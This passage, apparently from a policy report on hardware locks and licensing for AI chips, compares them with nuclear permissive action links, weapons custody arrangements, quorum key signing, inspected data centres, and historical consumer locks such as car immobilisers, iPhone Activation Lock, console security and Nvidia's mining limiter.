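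In 1979, the mathematicians George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a partial solution, a way to divide a code so that several people must combine their parts to recover it. Suppose the code is 7. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each officer one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two officers can draw the line and find the 7. A single officer learns nothing about the code, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. Military planners normally require two officers and give parts to enough people that at least two should survive an attack. A quorum for signing chip licences can use related mathematics.

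Resistance to PALs was also political. In lecture slides, Bellovin (2004) listed as reasons both the fear that locks would make weapons unreliable and resentment at the idea that the military could not be trusted. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) added that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal.

The generals came to accept locks because they could deploy locked weapons more freely. They wanted nuclear weapons near the West German border, where they expected to need them against a Soviet-led invasion. But the invaders might overrun those positions within hours, or a desperate junior officer might fire without permission. Locks reduced both risks. They also made it easier to scatter weapons in a crisis so that an enemy could not destroy them all at once.

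This argument made PALs useful to the people who had to use them, but it weakened the case that they would make the world safer. A lock reduces the danger from each captured weapon, but the total danger may not fall if locks encourage commanders to put many more weapons within the enemy's reach. A government that approved riskier chip exports because the chips had locks would face the same problem.

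### Submarines and the British exception

The US Navy's weapons were largely exempt because foreign troops did not have custody of them, an enemy was unlikely to capture them at sea, and communicating with submarines was difficult. Extremely low frequency radio, which can reach a submerged submarine, carries only about one bit a minute after error correction. At that speed, a 12-digit code would take about 40 minutes to arrive and a 64-byte digital signature about eight and a half hours.

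The Navy at first relied on procedures that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew, and only later added coded controls to its missile submarines. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that the warheads on submarine and silo missiles now have PALs, but that these are already unlocked when the warheads are mounted on the missiles. The PALs protect the warheads in storage and transit. Once the warheads are mounted, separate codes and keys for the missiles protect against an unauthorised launch.

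Britain chose not to require a code that someone ashore could withhold. Its government worried that, under the American system, a submarine commander would be unable to fire if an attack killed the president and every lawful successor. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, British submarines therefore carry the material needed to arm their missiles in safes under the officers' control. The safes also hold a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire.

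Britain thus gives more weight to "always" and relies on its officers for "never". This is defensible for a submarine meant to retaliate after the government at home has been destroyed. Its crew belongs to one navy, and nobody else can easily get aboard. The same arrangement would have made little sense for weapons loaded on aircraft with another country's pilots.

### Fourteen years instead of two

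The programme Kennedy chose was supposed to finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made it one of the government's most urgent projects. Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not, although even the cheapest of Wiesner's options included them. During the crisis, Kennedy sent orders for the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without presidential permission.

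In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. The US defence secretary then discovered that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Fitting PALs to the rest took another two years, so a job planned for about two years took 14.

In 1981 about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. Wiesner had accepted these in 1962 as a temporary measure for weapons that were difficult to convert. Computers Are Bad says the whole arsenal had PALs in 1987, but that is hard to reconcile with the Navy's exemption. In 2005 Elliott still listed the type of PAL on missile warheads as unknown.

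Hardware locks on AI chips could spread faster than locks on nuclear weapons did, because data centres replace chips much more often than governments replace warheads. But the nuclear programme was delayed with presidential backing, a modest budget and only one owner. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips starts when chipmakers begin serious work, so it excludes any time chipmakers spend resisting.

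### Eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks comes from Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer for the US silo-based Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set their unlock code to 00000000 so that the locks would not delay a launch. The crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had dialled in any other code. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had ordered the locks, did not know this until Blair told him decades later.

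The Air Force denied the story, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with documents. The 1973 technical manual shows the panel set to eight zeros and gives this as the normal setting. The zeros could have been a resting position rather than the code, but the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else before the crew turned the switch that enabled the missiles. The 1978 manual did have such a step. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, since declassified, describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with their orders.

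This evidence strongly supports Blair's main claim that crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles until 1977, whatever the digits were. His case is weaker for the early years. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on these locks until a feasibility report was ready. Press accounts that date the zeros from 1962 therefore probably start too early. Computers Are Bad suggests that the zeros belonged to a transitional period before the lock was officially in service. That could make the Air Force's denial technically true, but the transition would have lasted years.

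Bellovin accepts that the code was set to zeros but argues that Blair called the wrong device a PAL. A PAL is inside the warhead and protects it even if someone removes the warhead from the missile. The Minuteman code belonged to a "use control" system, which governs the missile's launch. On this reading, the zeros don't show that anyone could bypass a PAL, but they do show that an operator who dislikes a lock can defeat it without a technical attack while the people in charge believe it is working. A chip regulator would therefore need regular proof that each lock was switched on, which is one use for attestation.

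Accounts differ on why the Air Force finally changed the system. Bellovin credits Blair, who had complained to Congress and published an article in 1977 about terrorists seizing missiles. According to the Strategic Air Command's history, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed a technical safeguard to replace the check the second officer had provided. Both explanations may be true, but the second resembles what happened in Europe, where commanders accepted locks once the locks let them do something they already wanted to do.

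Minuteman crews now need a code from outside to launch, but the code is hard to revoke once they have it. Blair, Philippe and Weiner warn that a president who ordered a limited strike might also send codes for further strikes in case communications failed. The crews would still have those codes if the president then decided to stop. To invalidate them, staff would have to deliver new codes and equipment by hand, which often takes a full day at a missile base. A submarine might need days or weeks just to return to port. An AI chip licence that expires on its own avoids this problem.

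### What the nuclear record can show

No public account describes anyone bypassing a modern PAL to detonate a weapon. This is weaker evidence of the locks' security than it seems, because there is also no public record of a thief obtaining such a weapon and trying. Competing government agencies have attacked the weapons' protections in tests, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, but the results are not public. The government would have good reason to keep them secret if an agency had found a way past the lock.

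The permissive action link (PAL) has never been a nuclear weapon's only protection. Armed forces guard the weapons, inspectors arrive without warning, and nobody may approach a weapon alone. A thief would have to get past these protections before trying to defeat the PAL. By contrast, an AI company that owned its accelerators could spend months in its own building trying to defeat their locks without anyone else knowing.

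Locking AI chips would also involve far more devices and tighter limits on cost. The US had about 7,000 nuclear weapons to lock in Europe and was willing to protect them almost regardless of cost. Petrie's calculations assume a million AI chips, which companies would buy partly on price.

The United States offered information about PALs to other nuclear powers, and approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971. This suggests it did not expect the locks to fail as soon as a capable rival understood them, which is encouraging for chip designers. However, a country with its own bombs would also have gained little from unlocking a stolen one.

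The biggest difference is ownership. The US government owned both the weapons and the locks, so it could accept that a false alarm might send an expensive weapon back to the factory. In 1977, when the Strategic Air Command wanted the Minuteman code to come from outside, it replaced the panels in its own launch centres. A regulator could not make such a change to accelerators in a foreign company's data centre unless the company let the regulator's technicians in.

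## Who holds the device and who holds the key

Before the United States had coded locks for its nuclear weapons, it controlled them mainly through custody, or physical possession. The government deliberately kept custody separate from the authority to use the weapons. A country that bought AI chips but needed another country's licences to run them would similarly have custody of the chips without the authority to use them.

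### Civilian custody of the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of all American nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the armed forces had to plan for nuclear war without having any of the weapons. They could not even practise with empty bomb casings, because nobody could see one without a full FBI investigation first.

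Some bomb designs had a removable core of fissile material, so the Atomic Energy Commission could keep the cores and let the military have everything else. In June 1950 President Truman transferred 90 bombs without cores for training. Later that year the government moved more coreless bombs to England, Guam and a few aircraft carriers, and planned to fly the cores out if it needed them.

The AEC lost its monopoly during the Korean War. On 6 April 1951 Truman told its chairman, Gordon Dean, that some complete bombs would go to the Air Force. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US government weapons plant, Truman feared that Chinese and Soviet forces gathering near Korea would drive the Americans out.

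Ten years later, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* gave President Kennedy's national security adviser a history of the transfers that followed. In 1953 President Eisenhower gave the military enough cores for the bombs it already had. In 1955 he ordered the AEC to keep custody of the most powerful weapons at the bases, but from June 1956 the AEC could name military officers as its custodians, so the military held the weapons while the AEC kept formal custody. Another directive that year transferred the entire stockpile to the military automatically in an emergency, which, as Wellerstein notes, commanders could declare themselves.

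When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. By the time he left in 1961, the military held 90% of about 18,000. The AEC still held as many as 1,800 weapons, more than the entire 1953 stockpile, but keeping those could not stop the military from using the rest.

Wellerstein found that nuclear weapons moved from civilian to military custody for several reasons, not through a single decision. Officials wanted weapons that were ready to use quickly, later commissioners resisted less, and designers began sealing the core inside the bomb, so civilians no longer had a separate part to withhold. Designers could have kept the core separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

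Civilians kept the authority to order an attack. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, the policy that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons goes back to a 1948 National Security Council paper. But that policy is a rule about whose orders to obey, and unlike custody, it puts no physical obstacle in the way of someone who ignores it.

### Two keys for one missile

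The 1946 law also affected Britain, where the US stationed 60 Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* says the law is why the warheads stayed under American control while the Royal Air Force operated the missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the duties of the American detachment with the first squadron included keeping and maintaining the warheads and receiving American orders to release them.

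Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, explain how the British and American governments shared control of the missiles. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer took orders through a separate national chain of command, so either government could refuse.

The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which was a stronger safeguard. But preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were already attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the government decided in May 1960 to attach the warheads.

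That decision left very little of American custody. According to a description prepared for the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The British held the other key, so they could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

The dual-key system had flaws. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that devising ways around the system was "a game we all played", apparently to find its weaknesses.

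The two vetoes also differed in strength. The Thors never had permissive action links, and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch. A chip regulator with a signing key but no staff in the data centre would be weaker still and depend entirely on the lock.

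### Warheads in Ukraine, codes in Moscow

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, about 600 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers, and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons. The shorter-range weapons had all gone to Russia by June 1992. Moscow kept operational control of the rest, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

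Ukraine wanted at least the power to veto a launch. At a meeting in April 1992, officials discussed a "blocking button", but the head of the Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems said that nobody could add one to the control system without Russia's agreement. Ukraine therefore had the missiles on its territory but no technical means of launching them or stopping Moscow from doing so.

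Ukraine's physical custody of the warheads grew stronger without anyone moving them, because former Soviet soldiers began swearing loyalty to Ukraine. By mid-1993, the guards at all four central warhead stores had done so. The top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control are weak. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers expected deciphering the codes to take six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who thought Ukraine could break the codes and gain full operational control within 12 to 18 months. The Belfer Center says only that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme in "a relatively short time".

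The two numerical estimates measure different things, since someone who has deciphered a code may still be unable to aim or maintain a missile. Neither comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. Russian officers also had a reason to alarm Western governments about Ukraine. The *Time* report that carried their estimate said there was little doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, but Budjeryn finds that leading politicians wanted recognition, compensation and security guarantees, and that few people proposed keeping the weapons as a deterrent.

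Ukraine had designed and built its 46 SS-24 missiles, and it had the company that made their guidance systems. *Ukraine*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, predicted that the country would keep those missiles and develop an independent nuclear capability. But Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* points out that only Russia could design and produce warheads, and a later Ukrainian national security adviser recalled that the country lacked the money and time to make the arsenal independent. The codes alone could plausibly have delayed Ukraine by about a year, but nobody tested this.

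The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996, nearly three years after guards loyal to Ukraine took over the stores. That is about twice as long as the longest estimate, so if the estimates were roughly right, the codes alone could not have protected the weapons for the whole period. The codes gave Ukraine, Russia and the US time to negotiate. Under an agreement in January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations in exchange for the material in the warheads, and the US covered the cost. Ukraine also received security assurances from Russia, the US and Britain that December.

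In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia and other states that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any state asked to give up custody of its AI chips now has a reason to doubt the promises it gets in return.

A delay would be more useful against someone trying to unlock AI chips than against someone trying to unlock a warhead, because chips quickly lose their relative value. A warhead unlocked after 18 months is as destructive as before. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every ten months, the trend Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips, a stock of chips that made up 10% of the total would make up less than 3% after 18 months.

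### How many people should hold the key

The Thor missiles needed both of their two keys. A chip licence can require a quorum of key holders in at least two ways. Each chip can have several public keys built in and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the holders can use a threshold signature, in which each uses part of a key to produce part of a signature. The parts combine into one ordinary signature, and nobody has to assemble the whole key on a machine where a thief could copy it.

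Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of failing to sign when needed, because of a lost key, a broken server or a refusal. Suppose also that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each holder's key, and that all these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that lawful signing is blocked | Chance that an attacker can forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
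| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

If all three of three holders must sign, one failure is enough to block a licence, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A forger needs all three keys, which has a chance of 0.05³, or about 0.01%. With three of five, it takes three failures to block a licence. The chance of exactly three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.11%

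where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Adding the small chance of four or five failures gives 0.12%. The chance of forgery is the same because an attacker also needs three of the five keys.

Requiring three of five holders to sign therefore makes both kinds of failure about 40 times less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring three of three protects better against forgery but makes lawful signing much less reliable. That can be sensible for a missile, which stays on the ground if signing fails, but it is a poor choice for chips, which are supposed to work almost all the time.

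These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of each other. If all five store their keys in the same model of device, one flaw could expose or disable all five keys. A 1% chance of such a shared failure would raise the chance of a blocked licence from 0.1% to 1.1%. Holders in the same country are not independent either, because its government can order them all to sign or all to refuse. The holders should therefore use different equipment, work in different places and answer to different authorities, although this makes the system slower and more expensive to run.

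### Lost keys

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional society for encryption researchers, could not read the result of its leadership election. Decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one trustee had permanently lost theirs. The association reran the election and changed the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, that change would reduce the chance of being locked out from 14% to 0.7%, but raise the chance that an attacker holds enough keys from 0.01% to 0.7%.

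People mishandle keys even at the highest level of government. Knight-Boyle cites reports that President Clinton lost his nuclear authorisation codes for months. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered the card from the rubbish.

An authoriser that signs licences every day would notice a missing key immediately, but a reserve holder who rarely signs might not notice for months. Losses also accumulate if nobody replaces the missing keys. If each of five holders has a 5% chance per year of losing their key, the chance that three or more keys are gone after five years is 8%.

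Regular tests can reveal a loss while enough holders remain to repair it. With a suitable threshold system, those holders can create new parts for the same signing key, so a replacement holder can join without anyone changing the public key in millions of chips. Theft is harder to discover, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. A holder should therefore replace any key that has left their custody, as Reagan's card did, even if it still works.

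### Who should sign licences

The simplest choice to hold the key is the chip's maker, which already signs the firmware and has the expertise to protect a signing key. But a company that makes its money selling chips has little reason to refuse licences to a good customer. It could also go out of business while its chips are still in use, and its government could order it to withhold a licence.

A government agency has less commercial interest in approving a licence. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that national regulators could eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, and that companies which refuse oversight should not be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. If the regulator also signed licences, it would keep this influence after the chips were delivered. A domestic company could challenge a refusal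 in court, but a foreign buyer would depend on a government it could not influence.

Even if a regulator issues the licences for a firmware lock, anyone with the maker's key can still sign firmware that removes the licence check. Requiring a quorum to issue licences would offer little protection if one employee could sign new firmware, so the maker's key needs a quorum too.

Several states could also sign licences jointly. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national regulators. Under a connected agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. The agency could also hold one of the signing keys or manage a system in which member states hold them, though this would not necessarily be part of its role.

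Counting keys is misleading if some states always act together. Suppose three of five states must sign, and three of them are close allies. The allies can license their own chips without asking the other two, and can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If four states must sign, the allies need at least one of the others, but any two states can stop every chip. A quorum can protect against one unreliable member, but changing the number of required signatures can't make two hostile groups cooperate.

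Using different quorums for different decisions would help. Ordinary renewals might need approval from two of five states, so that a dispute would be less likely to shut down hospitals and businesses. Firmware changes might need four of five, because a forged licence expires but malicious firmware can remove the lock permanently. But with the two-state rule for renewals, four states would have to refuse before a chip stopped, so two states that wanted to continue a dangerous project could keep renewing each other's licences.

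### Keeping chips in a few inspected places

Governments could also rely on custody of the chips instead of locks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computation and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites.

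Most of this could start with existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could then send out a model's answers but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. The inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see the operator's code.

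The industry is concentrated enough for this to be realistic. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of AI computing power. Belfield found that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he compared them with each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

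Smaller sites are easier to hide. At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 accelerators use 12 megawatts, or 1/400 as much. Smaller sites also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the slowest rate and three at the fastest. An agreement that exempts small clusters would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research into better algorithms, which Barnett also proposes.

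Custody is much less useful once a dangerous model exists. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to find and monitor even very small clusters. He thinks this may be too difficult, and argues for preventing the training of such models.

Consolidation also has political and economic drawbacks. Companies would have to move equipment, governments would have to admit inspectors from rival states, and a few large sites would be attractive targets for sabotage. Military data centres are a particular problem because states may refuse to let foreigners inspect them. The AEC lost custody of nuclear weapons through a series of similar exceptions, most of them small and each with a military justification. An agreement could guard against this by limiting the total computing power exempt from inspection, so that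 anyone who wanted a new exception would have to give up an old one.

If states do not trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power. A shutdown is easy to check and needs no special hardware, but it ends all lawful use of those chips.

Inspectors can report that a government has expelled them, but they cannot stop it from keeping the chips. Like Ukraine, the host country has the equipment and probably commands the guards. Even locks that were far from perfect would help here. A lock that takes six months to defeat gives little protection in a secret building, where the owner can work on it unseen. But inspectors who visited a data centre every month would probably discover the attempt while most of the chips were still locked. If the host expelled the inspectors, other governments would have up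 to six months to respond.

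## Locks on consumer products

Thieves and owners have tried to defeat the locks on cars, phones and game consoles for decades, which has produced data, missing from the nuclear record, on how often locks fail. Failure rates differ between the two groups. A thief usually wants to use or sell the product quickly, while an owner who dislikes a lock can work on it at home for years.

### Cars that thieves could not start

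An engine immobiliser keeps a car's electrical circuits off unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by connecting wires. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measured the effect on thefts of 24 common models, using Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008.

This is unusually good evidence because the rule depended on a car's year of manufacture, not its risk of theft. A general change in crime or policing would have affected old and new cars alike. Makers also fitted the device to different models in different years, which helped separate the device's effect from that of a car's age. Alarms and central locking spread more gradually, so they probably don't explain a sudden drop in theft.

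Van Ours and Vollaard report that the immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%, but this overstates their own result. Their equation predicts the natural logarithm of the theft rate, and the coefficient for the immobiliser is −0.72. The corresponding reduction is

1 − e^(−0.72) = 51%

The raw averages agree, at 3.9 thefts a year per 1,000 cars without the device and 1.9 with it.

Part of that gap exists because thieves turned to older cars. With the same correction, the risk for cars without an immobiliser rose by about 30%, although the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. Cars with the device had a 37% lower risk than before the change, rather than the 46% reported in the paper. Total thefts would have fallen by less than 37% until the older cars left the road. Chip buyers could likewise turn to older, unlocked chips for several years.

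Immobilisers worked best on cheap cars, roughly halving the risk of theft for the two cheapest classes. The estimated reduction for executive cars was only 15%, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Before immobilisers, thieves stole executive cars about four times as often as small city cars. Police investigators thought the device mainly stopped joyriders, while professionals could steal the keys or take the car away on a truck. After about ten years, thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics to start it without the original key.

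Immobilisers still cost much less than the thefts they prevented. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that immobilisers, at €50 per car, cost €1,500 for each theft prevented, and that a theft costs society €5,000 or more. The corrected effect raises the first figure to about €1,900. The legal requirement also greatly increased adoption. Twenty years after immobilisers came on the market, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third of American cars.

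### Phones that thieves could not reuse

In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's password. According to SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch*, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco between January 2013 and December 2014. In London, monthly phone thefts halved after September 2013. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung products rose as iPhone thefts fell, so some thieves seem to have switched to other brands.

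These figures are much weaker evidence than the car study because they only compare thefts before and after the lock was introduced. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reported that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell 22% over the same period. If iPhone thefts would have fallen 22% anyway, the lock accounts for a further drop of about 23%, since 0.60 / 0.78 = 0.77.

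The timing also raises doubts. Apple did not turn the lock on by default until September 2014 (PYMNTS, 2015), so many iPhones had no active lock for most of the period. The lock could still have protected those phones if thieves could not tell which phones had it on. The officials who published the figures also had a stake in them. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* names the mayor of London, San Francisco's district attorney and New York's attorney general, who together led the campaign for such locks.

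Activation Lock did not end the trade in stolen phones. In October 2025 London's Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Even if nobody can reactivate a phone, its screen, camera and other parts can still be sold. Apple began extending the lock to individual parts in 2024, presumably because thieves were profiting from them.

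### Game consoles and their owners

Console makers use signed software and secure boot, much like the proposed chip locks, to stop owners from running copied games. *Playstation 3 Hacking* compares how long the locks on several devices lasted, and later news reports complete the picture:

| Console | Released | Time until a public break |
|---|---|---|
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months |
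| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | About 1 year |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years |
| Xbox One | 2013 | Over 12 years |

The PlayStation 3's lock failed because of a mistake at Sony. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* explains that Sony reused the same number in a signature calculation that needs a new random number each time. Such repetition lets an outsider work out the private key. Hackers could then run any software on any PlayStation 3, and Sony could not fix the problem without making existing games unplayable. Whoever authorises chip licences could make the same mistake, and the lock would then fail however good the chips were.

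The Xbox One is a more encouraging example of a hardware lock. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), a talk by the Microsoft engineer Chen, noted that hackers had opened every earlier console to piracy, but not the Xbox One or PlayStation 4. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026) reported that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen had defeated the Xbox One by disturbing its voltage during start-up. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update, but the attack works only on the 2013 model and requires several hardware modifications to each console.

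Twelve years is longer than the five-year life that Petrie assumes for an AI chip. But the lock may have lasted that long partly because attackers had little interest in breaking it. Microsoft has let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a developer mode since 2016, which removed one reason to attack the lock.

The attackers' motives may also have mattered for the PlayStation 3. Fail0verflow, the group that broke its security, said it acted because Sony had removed the option to run Linux, a free operating system. GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* called this explanation too simple, because pirates had been trying to break the console for years. Yet *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists several devices that people first broke to run Linux or home-made programs, which enabled piracy as a side effect. A chip lock that also blocked harmless research would probably attract more attackers than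 one aimed only at very large training runs.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold processors with a lock on what they can compute. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that software on its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Games and other work would run at full speed. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners.

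The company was confident in the lock. It told PC Gamer that users could not remove it because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. (A driver is the software through which a computer controls a device.)

Nvidia undid much of this itself within three weeks of the card's launch. In March 2021 it released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. As Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021), Nvidia withdrew the download but could not recall copies already downloaded, and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, which large mining operations tended not to use,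 and because another of the driver's checks still worked.

No attacker had to break any cryptography, and the same kind of mistake could defeat a licence check in an AI chip's firmware. An expiry date or rollback protection would have limited the harm. Nvidia added rollback protection to revised cards in May, as Smith reported in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (2021). It also extended the limit to new units of three more models, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", but exempted its most expensive gaming card, the RTX 3090, and did not change cards already sold.

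By August 2021, developers of mining software had raised the speed of locked cards from 50% to 70% of the full mining rate. Other miners used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored the full rate on nearly all the locked cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The two exceptions had a newer version of the lock. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported soon afterwards that NiceHash had restored 90% of their speed. Owners only had to install a program, so unlocking each additional card took almost no effort.

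Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining in September 2022. A month later, Nvidia removed its limit on mining speed in an ordinary driver update without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer tested the update and found that a locked card mined a similar currency more than a third faster (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

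The lock lowered resale prices while it lasted. In August 2021, TechSpot's *GPU pricing 2021 update* (2021) found that most locked RTX 3060 Ti cards sold on eBay for around $850, while unlocked ones cost at least $1,250. A locked card therefore cost about 32% less and, with the bypass available at the time, mined 30% less, so the discount for this model nearly matched the loss in mining performance. This is good evidence that a lock lowers resale value and that each partial bypass restores some of it.

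It is harder to say whether the lock moved miners to other products. CoinDesk (2022) reported that sales of Nvidia's mining processors fell from $266 million to $105 million and then $24 million in successive quarters. Few miners therefore seem to have switched to them for long. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia wrote that nearly all its current desktop gaming cards shipped with the lock, but that it had little idea how much demand came from miners.

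Halving the speed was also not enough to make mining unprofitable. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day. A miner who paid the list price of $330 would recover the money in 66 days at full speed and 132 days at half speed, ignoring changes in the currency's price. At 1% of full speed, the level in RAND's proposal for AI chips, recovering the money would take 18 years.

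The mining limit had to recognise one kind of work, so miners could get around it by disguising their work or mixing it with other work. Neither method would help them against a licence that stops all computation. But Nvidia has had trouble with simpler restrictions too. Its drivers prevented RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, making the cards less useful for AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers in 2024 that removed this limit. The restriction existed only in software, so it was weaker than the designs Petrie proposes.

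### Guns that buyers did not want

A personalised or "smart" gun fires only for an authorised user, whom it might recognise by a fingerprint or a radio signal from a watch. This could prevent a child or a thief from firing it. But many buyers want a gun for self-defence and fear that a flat battery or an unreadable fingerprint could stop it from firing when they need it. Generals saw the same conflict between "always" and "never" in nuclear locks, but gun buyers can choose another product.

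In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would require dealers in the state to sell only personalised handguns. The requirement would take effect about three years after such a gun first went on sale anywhere in the United States. The law exempted the police, and opponents asked why civilians should have to rely on these guns if police officers did not.

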